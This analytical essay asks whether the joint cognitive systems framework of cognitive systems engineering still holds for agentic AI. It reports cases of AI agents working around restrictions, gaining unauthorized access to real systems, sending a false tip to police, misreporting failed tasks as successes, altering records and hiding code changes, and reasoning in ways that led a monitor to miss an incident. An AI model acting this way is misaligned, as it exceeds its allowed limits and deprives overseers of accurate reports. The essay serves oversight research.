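# How well the joint cognitive systems analogy transfers to advanced and agentic AI

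## What a joint cognitive system is and what it assumes about the machine

Cognitive systems engineering (CSE) is the study and design of people and machines as one working unit. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named the field in a 1983 paper and set out its foundations in their 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*. They use "joint cognitive system" to mean a group of people and machines treated as a single system and judged by how well the whole keeps control of its work. Examples include an airliner's crew with its autopilot, and a control-room shift with its alarms, displays and written procedures.

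The field owes a good deal to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators misread the state of their reactor while a fault grew into a partial meltdown. The safety theories of the day could not explain how trained people surrounded by instruments became so confused. An investigator who examined only the operators or only the equipment would find mistakes or a stuck valve, but would miss how the instruments had misled the operators. In those years, automation was also taking over manual control in control rooms, leaving people to monitor, plan and manage faults, and early artificial intelligence programs had begun to offer diagnoses.

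Researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. A common safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, check or be able to stop what the system does. This safeguard is supposed to cover several dangers, including misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intend. CSE's founders had little reason to plan for misalignment. Whether their approach still applies depends on its assumptions about the machine.

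### Judging the whole

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and adjust its actions. People fit this definition, and Woods allowed that some computer programs might too. Two years earlier, he and Hollnagel had treated the combination of person and program as a further cognitive system, whose overall performance designers could measure and improve.

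The article criticized expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge and use it to diagnose or advise. In a typical session, the user starts the program, enters the data it requests, and then accepts or overrides its answer. Developers judged these programs by whether their answers were usually correct. Woods objected that this design uses the person as an interface between the machine and the world. The person gathers data and filters out bad answers, and the filtering is difficult work for which the design offers almost no support. Woods quotes a complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. The program connects all but five wires and leaves those to an engineer, who has to rethink the problem from the start because they don't know why the program placed anything where it did.

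Woods instead proposed the criterion that the person and machine together should do better than either could alone, which is not guaranteed. He describes analyses that model an automated monitor and a human supervisor as two decision makers in series, where the monitor raises alarms and the person confirms or dismisses them. In those models, the pair could perform well above or well below the machine alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alarm and on the person's workload and monitoring habits. A monitor biased toward or against alarms quickly lost its value as evidence, even when it was a sensitive detector on its own. The machine's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how accurate the machine and its supervisor will be together.

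James Alty and Michael Coombs found similar evidence when they observed computer users who went to human advisors for help. In the unsatisfactory encounters, the advisor ran the conversation much as an expert system would, asking for particular facts, thinking, and then giving a solution with little explanation, often to a related problem rather than the user's actual one. In the successful encounters, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods therefore described a good machine consultant as a member of staff that warns of side effects, recalls relevant information and criticizes plans, while the person remains in charge.

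### Technicians and an expert system

Much of this was argument from design principles, but *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reports observations of technicians troubleshooting equipment with the help of an expert system. Woods later explained the study's design in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993). He calls this kind of study a field experiment. The participants are real practitioners with substantive tools and problems, but the researchers choose the cases to examine a particular psychological question. In this study, they chose cases in which straightforward diagnosis would run into trouble. These involved miscommunication, an impasse, an error in the expert system's knowledge base, or several faults at once.

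The researchers then described each session twice, once in the language of the trade and once in general cognitive terms, so that others could compare the results with work in other fields. They also published the encoded records. Woods, in Klein's volume, treats this as an exception in a literature where readers usually have to accept or reject an investigator's interpretation as a whole.

The program's design gave the technician the role of data gatherer. Some technicians passively answered its questions and carried out its instructions. Others actively formed their own idea of the fault, used it to work out the purpose of the program's requests, and noticed when its diagnosis was going wrong. The active technicians did better. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) summarizes the general result as brittleness. The program controlled the problem-solving, any thinking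 the technician did happened in parallel, outside the dialogue, and the arrangement coped badly with complications. The book also points out that the technician remained responsible for the diagnosis although the program had effectively taken over authority for it.

The study reports no success rates, and because the researchers chose difficult cases, we could learn little about an ordinary working day from a count of failures. The study is much stronger evidence of how this kind of arrangement breaks down than of how often it does.

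The explanation has some support from elsewhere. Instructions leave gaps, and a person needs some understanding of their purpose to fill them. Woods and colleagues cite an experiment in which people assembling an electrical circuit made more errors when they had only a list of steps than when the text also related the steps to the circuit's structure and function. Nuclear operators working from paper procedures got into difficulty when they kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, or when they correctly saw that the rules no longer fitted but adapted them badly. Neither case involved an expert system, which suggests that the technicians' trouble came more from following directions passively than from anything peculiar to computers.

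### Observability and directability

CSE researchers usually name two properties that the active technician would need from a machine, observability and directability. Observability is how easily a supervisor can tell what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily a supervisor can change or stop what a machine is doing as conditions change. A machine can have one property without the other. For example, a program may display every step it takes but offer no way to redirect it short of shutting it down, while a machine that is easy to stop may give its supervisor no indication of when to stop it.

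*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, including Woods, explains why both properties matter more as machines improve. It splits autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Problems arise when the two are out of balance. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities warrant, and under-rely on it when they give it less. The essay's example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a different problem arises when ability and freedom are both high and well matched, because people working with such a machine often cannot follow what it is doing. Woods calls this kind of machine "strong silent automation."

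### The dispute over dividing the work

An older and simpler approach to design is to list which tasks people do better and which machines do better, then assign each task accordingly. A committee of the US National Research Council drew up the best-known list in 1951, in preparation for a national air traffic control system. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the method in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title plays on the abbreviation for "men are better at, machines are better at." They object that it treats work as a fixed stock of tasks that a designer can divide between people and machines, a belief Bradshaw and colleagues call the "substitution myth." Automation changes the work, because someone has to set the machine up, watch it, interpret its output and take over when it fails, and none of those tasks was on the original list. Dekker and Woods therefore think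 that who does what matters less than how people and machines work together.

The same objection applies to levels of automation, the scales that run from fully manual work to a machine acting alone. A US Defense Science Board task force, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, urged the Department of Defense to stop debating such levels. A military mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and each may have a different division of labor at a given moment. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels cannot always be ranked, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness.

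The human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied that levels of automation remain useful because designers have to decide how much of each function the machine will perform, whatever their theory of teamwork. In experiments comparing different levels, Kaber and Endsley had found that this choice affected how well people kept track of a situation and recovered when the automation failed.

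The reply seems right within limits. A level is a reasonable label for one design decision about one function, and experiments can compare such decisions. But it describes a whole working arrangement poorly, and that was the use Dekker and Woods had most reason to fear. A level describes an AI agent's work even less well, because the agent may search, plan, write and execute under quite different degrees of supervision during one task.

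### The idea applied to present AI

Wei Xu, a researcher in human-centered AI, has applied the idea of a joint cognitive system to current technology most directly. A framework he developed with Zaifeng Gao treats the person and the AI as two cognitive agents cooperating in one human-led system. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, contrasts this with the older relation of user and tool. Conventional software follows fixed rules and waits for instructions. An AI system may start actions of its own, adapt to situations its designers did not foresee, and behave unpredictably, so trust and situation awareness must be mutual. Xu insists that people keep the leading role and the final decision, partly in answer to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who warns that talk of human-AI "teams" could lead to a loss of human control.

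Xu's framework makes human leadership a design requirement, but it does not show that people can lead such systems. Xu grants that current AI falls short of being an effective collaborator. The framework also implies that someone supervising an unpredictable machine is in a different position from a technician with a rule-based program, even if the diagram of the joint system looks the same.

In a 2023 paper on designing human-AI systems for complex settings, Neelam Naikar and colleagues argue that most models of human-machine teaming describe one person working with one machine, whereas the response to a wildfire or a pandemic involves many teams in many places, using many different tools. This criticism applies to any account limited to two agents. It leaves the original idea largely intact, since a joint cognitive system can have any number of members, and Naikar and colleagues draw on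 the concept as part of their remedy.

### Three assumptions about the machine

We can infer three assumptions about the machine from the examples and proposed remedies in the literature on joint cognitive systems, though Hollnagel and Woods did not lay down axioms about what a machine must be like to belong to one.

One assumption is that the machine cooperates. The complications Woods lists for the 1987 study include misunderstandings and faulty knowledge, but not a program working against the technician. Bradshaw and colleagues ask that a machine be a "team player" whose state and actions others can observe and predict. Related work describes a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement in which the parties to joint work commit to shared goals and to maintaining coordination. Better displays and controls are a sensible remedy for a machine that is mistaken, rigid or silent, but it is much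 less clear what they achieve if the machine's own goals give it a reason to mislead the person reading the display.

The literature also assumes that designers built the machine for a known job. Woods wants designers to find out what makes people competent or incompetent in a particular domain before deciding what to build. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that every machine design presupposes certain tasks, goals and boundary conditions. This assumption holds well for an expert system that troubleshoots one type of equipment, but badly for a general-purpose agent, because users give it tasks its developers never considered.

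The final assumption is that people can learn the limits of the machine's competence. The range of situations in which a machine performs adequately is called its competence envelope, and a supervisor who knows roughly where the envelope ends knows when to step in. This assumption was weakly supported from the beginning. In 1985, Woods questioned whether users could learn to recognize the kinds of situation in which a program usually goes wrong, or could tell from an answer that something was wrong with it. He admitted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He was writing about programs with a narrow subject and a fixed set of rules, whose users often knew the subject well.

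## Whether a machine with diverging goals can be a partner in joint work

CSE's fullest account of cooperation comes from research on how people coordinate. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, including Woods, 2004) extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to relay races, highway driving and football coaching. It treats work as joint when the parties intend to work together and each party's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet, because neither has to adjust to the other.

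Joint activity has four requirements. The parties must enter into a Basic Compact. They must be able to predict each other's actions reasonably well (mutual predictability) and redirect each other when conditions change (mutual directability). They must also maintain common ground, which is their shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. For example, common ground lets a relay runner say "stick" and have a teammate reach back for the baton.

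The Compact includes a commitment to "some degree of goal alignment," which only requires each party to relax some of its own goals. Drivers on a highway keep a Compact while going to different places, and two people having an angry argument keep one for as long as both want to continue. Klein and colleagues give the example of Alice, who leads Bob home from a party in a convoy of two cars. She has to drive more slowly than she would alone, give up a shorter but more complicated route, and tell Bob if she decides to leave the convoy.

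Diverging goals therefore don't rule out a machine as a partner. The Compact breaks down when one party abandons the joint goal without signaling it, and the breakdown is worst when that party still acts as if it were pursuing the goal.

The same researchers also set ten challenges for anyone designing an automated "team player." The agent should enter into a Compact, model what the other participants intend, and be predictable and directable. It should reveal its own status and intentions, interpret other people's signals, and negotiate goals. It should plan collaboratively, help manage everyone's attention, and help limit the effort that coordination takes. They thought no automation that existed then or was in prospect could enter fully into the kind of Compact people make with one another, but they hoped for restricted versions in which an agent could be a team member as a young child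 or a novice can.

These researchers thus treated cooperation as a design goal and did not believe that machines already cooperated. But they expected machines to fall short through lack of ability, like a novice who misreads signals and takes instructions too literally. The comparison with a novice doesn't cover an agent that understands its supervisor well and misleads them.

### The 737 MAX

CSE's standard explanation of why machines misbehave also emphasizes ability. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, applies this warning to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

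Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the aircraft. It pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be pitching up too far. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2015 someone at Boeing asked whether a failure of that one sensor could activate MCAS wrongly, and the company's test pilots dismissed the concern.

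On both flights the sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high when the aircraft's attitude was normal, so MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS could switch off after ten seconds, but it came on again five seconds later and kept doing so as long as the false readings continued. It also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots could counter with the electric trim switches on their control columns.

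The crew of the first plane, a Lion Air flight, did not know that MCAS existed, because neither their manuals nor their training mentioned it. The alert meant to warn of disagreeing sensors did not work in about 80% of the fleet. After the Lion Air crash, a new procedure told pilots to adjust the stabilizer with a manual wheel. The crew of the second plane, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, could not recover this way because the aerodynamic forces in the dive were too strong. Their only remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, but this also reactivated MCAS, which pushed the nose down again.

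MCAS acted as if the aircraft's nose was too high when it was not. Dekker and Woods object to the common claim that "the automation" worked and only a sensor failed. They count the sensor, the alerts and the crew's means of taking over as parts of one system, and they find that almost nothing in it was designed to help the crew supervise the automation. Their explanation is convincing partly because MCAS had no goal that the crew's confusion would serve. A timer and a bad sensor reading account for all of its repeated commands, even though they looked like a struggle against the pilots.

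### Three ways to fail

MCAS had a wrong model of the world. An AI agent can have an accurate model but a wrong goal, which is misalignment. It may also engage in strategic concealment, hiding or misreporting its behavior because the supervisor would otherwise correct it. A misaligned agent may pursue its goal openly, so evidence of misalignment is not by itself evidence of concealment.

Observability and directability work well when a machine has a wrong model of its situation. In the 737 crashes, MCAS would have behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching it. A working alert would have shown the crews that their sensors disagreed, and a better override would have let them stop MCAS without losing the powered trim they needed to recover.

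They work less well against a wrong goal. A supervisor sees only the agent's actions and has to infer the goal from them, and a good goal and a bad one may lead to the same actions through most of a task. If a user asks an agent for a program that passes a set of tests, the agent will write much the same code whether its goal is working software or only passing the tests, until it reaches a test that bad software can pass. Stopping the agent at that point prevents one bad action but doesn't change its goal, so it may look for another way to achieve it.

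Concealment is the hard case because the agent produces many of the signals its supervisor uses to judge it, including its final report, its explanation of what it did, the files it leaves behind and often its written reasoning. MCAS, by contrast, could fly the aircraft toward the ground but could not make the altimeter show a safe height. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. When an agent hides a failure, the supervisor has a working stop button but no reason to press it. Showing the agent's reports and reasoning in more detail does not make them more reliable.

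Observability can still help if it draws on records the agent does not write, such as a server's log of the requests it received. The original advice was that a machine should reveal its status and intentions, but if an agent may conceal things, the supervisor also needs a way to check what the agent reveals.

### What recent incidents reveal about motive

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases, they submitted sensitive forms, and in others they got around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence," meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping"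 when it cannot complete a task as given.

Persistence looks most like a wrong goal, because the agent seems to put finishing the task above a limit that somebody set. But an agent with a wrong model of the situation, which mistook the limit for a technical fault, would act the same way. Its actions alone don't show whether the goal or the model was wrong.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), but says its view may change.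 If Anthropic is right, Claude failed because it misunderstood its situation and treated a real police form as practice material, not because its goals diverged.

The tip to the police was false, but that is not evidence that Claude was hiding anything from Anthropic. The company took more than two months to notice, but this is not evidence of hiding either, because supervisors also miss things that agents do openly. The police later found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam.

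An earlier Anthropic assessment, from September 2026, separated the failures further. It examined security exercises in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July the company had explained the incidents much as Dekker and Woods explain MCAS, saying that Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September because the evidence for it was mostly Claude's own statements.

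The investigators then tested the explanation by rerunning the models from points in the original record with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 acted much as before when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead significantly less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. A mistaken view of the situation therefore explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, but much less of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

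The company found no attempt to conceal evidence in these incidents. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning also led one automated monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated, so that monitor would have missed the incident. These findings don't prove that the model intended to mislead, but a supervisor who relied on its account would have been misled.

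Diverging goals also reduce mutual predictability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. A supervisor who had watched a few uneventful runs would have had little warning of such actions.

### Agents that report success after failing

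Research on false reports comes closer to concealment. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, study what they call agentic upward deception, after the way that subordinates in human organizations hide bad news from superiors. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. A function *Φ* gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

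*Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)*

In other words, the report looks like success and the record shows failure. The formula contains no term for motive.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks that they had deliberately obstructed, for example by disabling the tool for reading a file. When the agents could not read a file, they failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. When the task was to download a document that did not exist, they made up a file and passed it off as the real one in 45% of cases. GPT-5 never did so in that test. It often wrote a substitute file too, but labeled the contents as synthetic, which is roughly what the Compact requires of a partner who cannot do their part. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents.

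In some logs, the agent recorded that it had found no value and then gave the user a specific number anyway, which a wrong model of the world doesn't explain. A wrong goal fits better, since the agent seems to aim for an answer that looks complete. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards helpful-looking answers and that agents receive only weak signals when a tool fails. They conclude that upward deception can arise without any objective to deceive.

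One follow-up experiment supports this more ordinary explanation. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, which left agents little room to say that a file would not open. Without the format requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. Telling agents not to guess and to report anomalies also helped, but between 25% and 50% of cases remained in the three models tested.

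So the study shows that agents misreport failures, often when the failure is in their own logs, but not that they do so to avoid correction. To test that, researchers would need to vary whether the user can discover the failure, and check whether the agent's report changes. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer set of tests, defines deception as goal-directed misrepresentation, which brings motive back into the definition. But researchers can observe a mismatch between the information an agent has and what it reports much more directly than they can observe the goal behind it.

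The closest evidence for strategic concealment is a set of case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript. The case studies appear in a discussion of models that pursue their own motivation against the user's instructions. Anthropic presents them as examples that developers can use to build measurements and safeguards, and they don't show how often agents conceal things in ordinary work.

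### Binding the agent, training it, and studying the whole system

CSE has a partial answer to the problem of diverging goals. "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" recommends policies, which are explicit limits that people can change while an agent is running and that hold without its cooperation. Anthropic imposed a broad limit of this kind when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Such limits hold whatever the agent's goals or reports, so they are a good safeguard against a wrong goal when designers can specify in advance which actions to block.

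That condition is difficult to meet for a general-purpose agent. Haiku 4.5's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but Bot Mutiny reports that they did not prohibit submitting forms. The instructions also depended on the model to follow them. Even a policy that can block an action cannot ensure that the agent's reports are true. Relying on policies replaces partnership with control. That may be acceptable, since CSE's own test is control of the work, but it gives up much of what the ten challenges were meant to achieve.

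Another reply is to train the agent to keep a compact. *Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access models, says that Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. This means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. We can read this as an attempt to train a Basic Compact, since Claude is meant to relax its other goals so that people can keep correcting it. The compact covers even the case in which those other goals are wrong, provided that the commitment to oversight survives.

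There is some evidence that training can change the relevant behavior. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. In a simulated version of the security exercise, two newer models were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real settings. It also concedes that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient.

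Klein and colleagues use the convoy example to show how hard it is to arrange a Compact by proxy, because Bob cannot be sure what an intermediary agreed with Alice. This suggests a further difficulty for the user of an AI agent, who is in Bob's position, with the developer as the intermediary. The user can read in a published constitution what the developer asked of the agent, but has to find out from the agent's conduct whether it agreed.

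A third reply supports CSE's practice of studying the whole system. Mitchell and colleagues note that when several agents share a task, failures can arise because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or because the other doesn't ask for it. A developer who tests the agents one at a time could miss these failures because they occur in the exchange between agents.

The security exercises also support studying the whole system, even though each run involved a single agent. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended, so an investigator who examined only Claude would have missed one of the causes. But the company also holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. Studying the whole system shows where a barrier was missing, but repairing that barrier does not correct the agent's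 biased reasoning or recklessness.

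## Whether people can supervise a machine that is general and often more able

Even an agent with the right goals makes mistakes, and its supervisor has to know when to expect them. A supervisor who knows the limits of the agent's competence can leave it alone on tasks well within those limits and watch it closely on tasks near them.

In the workplaces CSE's founders studied, people learned the limits of a machine built for one job. Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and practice handling its failures in a simulator. A technician who uses the same diagnostic program on the same equipment every week sees it go wrong often enough to notice a pattern. This learning was never complete, as Woods had warned, but the machine changed little from month to month, it did a limited range of work, and its operators had time to learn both the machine and the work.

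### The conditions behind the older research

In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) ask whether findings from that period still apply. They use a standard model that divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and specifying an action. A cockpit alarm covers the first two and leaves the pilot to decide what to do. A generative AI system covers all four at once. If someone asks it to answer a letter from their landlord, it picks out the relevant facts, interprets them, chooses a position and writes the reply.

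Research on automation has found a well-known "lumberjack effect," named after the idea that a bigger tree falls harder. The more of a job a machine takes over, the better routine performance becomes, and the worse people cope when the machine fails. Pak and colleagues point out that researchers established effects like this one exclusively with trained operators in bounded domains. Generative AI now supplies finished work on any subject to nearly a billion people, most of whom have no training in supervising it. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the old effects persist, intensify or change under these conditions, so their paper doesn't show that supervision fails.

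The loss of training is the least serious of these changes for professional work. A software engineer who reviews an agent's code is a trained operator in one sense, since they know software well even if they know little about the agent. The loss of a boundary is harder to make up for. An engineer who has watched an agent make 50 correct changes to a database still has little evidence about whether it can carry out a security review.

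Full automation also gives the supervisor fewer chances to notice a mistake. A pilot deciding how to respond to an alarm has to look at the situation, and may see that the alarm is false. Someone who receives a finished letter has no such chance unless they redo part of the work.

The range of tasks that a model can handle also changes quickly. METR is an organization that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR measure models' "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it roughly ten times longer after a year. A supervisor's experience from last winter may therefore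 be with a model that nobody uses anymore. The new model will no longer make some of the old mistakes, but people will also be giving it longer tasks, on which they have not yet seen it fail.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose a supervisor can't tell where the envelope ends and so checks everything. Whether this helps depends on how often the agent is wrong, as a small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows.

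An agent gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, for example by "fixing" code that already worked. After review, the error rate is

*e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)*

The first term counts errors the reviewer misses and the second counts errors the reviewer introduces. The total is lower than *e* only if *ce* is greater than *f(1 − e)*, or

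*c/f > (1 − e)/e*

If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

A reviewer might correct 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs, a ratio of 30. In 1,000 outputs from the first agent, this reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors and spoils 19 of the 950 correct outputs, so errors fall from 50 to 39. In 1,000 from the second agent, the reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but spoils about 20 of the 990 correct outputs, so errors rise from 10 to about 24. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, but the second agent's work contains fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

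The reviewer might also become worse at finding errors. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) notes that automation often makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder, and that usability studies now find this pattern in generative AI. If the obvious mistakes disappear first as agents improve, the remaining ones will be harder to catch, and *c* will fall along with *e*.

So far the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. But a missed error might delete a company's records, while a spoiled output might cost an hour's delay. If a missed error costs *k* times as much as a spoiled output, the condition becomes

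*c/f > (1 − e)/(ke)*

The table gives the ratio of *c* to *f* that a reviewer must exceed to reduce the total cost.

| Agent's error rate | Equal costs | Missed error costs 10 times as much | Missed error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 | 9.99 |

Suppose an error by the second agent does 100 times as much harm as an output spoiled by the reviewer. The reviewer in the example then more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the total harm by more than half, from 1,000 to about 420, where a spoiled output counts as one unit. The case for review is therefore strongest where an error would do great harm, even if the agent rarely makes one.

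The cost ratio depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A reviewer who can only hold back an action will mostly cause delays, but one who rewrites the agent's work can introduce errors as serious as the agent's own, which brings the ratio back toward one. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches serious errors as often as minor ones, which would be false for an agent that strategically conceals what it is doing. Counting the reviewer's time, which the formula leaves out, would raise the threshold further.

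### Whether people and AI do better together

Woods's criterion for a joint cognitive system was that person and machine should do better together than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

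The average found by Vaccaro and colleagues combines gains when people were better than the AI at the task with losses when the AI was better. Combinations also did relatively well at creating content and poorly at making decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final decision made the results worse. By the formula above, a reviewer improves on an AI with a 27% error rate if their ratio of corrections to spoiled answers exceeds 2.7, a low threshold that the people in that experiment did not reach.

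These results come from experiments that predate today's agents. The experiments also compare the person and machine together with whichever does better alone, so a pair can do worse than the machine and still beat the person. And an average over these experiments can't show whether review is worthwhile when a few errors do far more harm than the rest.

The most favorable newer result comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were significantly more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. Adding an AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, and so did adding a person to a group of AI models. Combining them helps because people and AI models make systematically different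 errors, which partly cancel out.

The study is good evidence that people can still contribute something, but it supports pooling their diagnoses with the machine's, not the usual human in the loop. Pooling helps because the two make different errors, some of which cancel out. A reviewer who reads the machine's answer before forming their own may repeat its errors, so fewer would cancel. The study also used written cases with known answers, which are very different from an agent's day-long task.

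Few studies make this kind of direct comparison for agents. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. They measured people and models separately, so their results don't show how a combination would perform. But the results do suggest that AI now outperforms people on a growing share of work, and this is the condition under which Vaccaro and colleagues found losses from combining the two.

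### Uneven ability

One reply is that an agent's competence is uneven. If a machine is much better than people at one part of a job and much worse at another, people clearly have a role in the part they do better. The finding that people help where they are stronger is then a reason for optimism.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows this unevenness in its estimates of how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. Between August and mid-October 2026, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Success rates were also lower for longer tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports October rates of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for those that would take four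 to eight.

If we count every unfinished task as an error, the threshold for useful review is about 3.8 for monitoring and one third for serving code. Nearly any competent reviewer meets both, so reviewers who add errors are not yet a problem in this kind of work. That problem is much more likely with short, routine outputs that an agent almost always gets right.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the best agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight attempts to update scientific programs. The agents could modernize the software and speed it up, but they could not judge whether the science was right. Much of the human work shifted from writing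 code to verifying results.

The reply is correct about the present, but it has two weaknesses. First, unevenness makes it harder to learn what an agent can do reliably. Few people would guess that an agent's success rate is three times as high on monitoring as on serving code. OpenAI knows this only because it can examine much of its own agents' work, while an ordinary user has only a few impressions. Published success rates by type of task could replace some of the experience that operators used to build up themselves, though someone would have to keep them current.

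Second, the weak areas are shrinking. EconoTimes reports that the success rate in March was 23% for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for the longer ones, so both rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise may not be due entirely to better agents. But a division of labor that relies on people being better at a particular task will need frequent revision.

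### Safety that depends on limited ability

CSE usually treats the limits of a machine's competence as a hazard. When a machine may be misaligned, those limits can also protect people, because the machine cannot carry out a harmful plan that is beyond its ability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this protection. The first claim in its argument that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among its limitations, the report lists that these capabilities could be stronger than the company believes, or could change suddenly as models grow.

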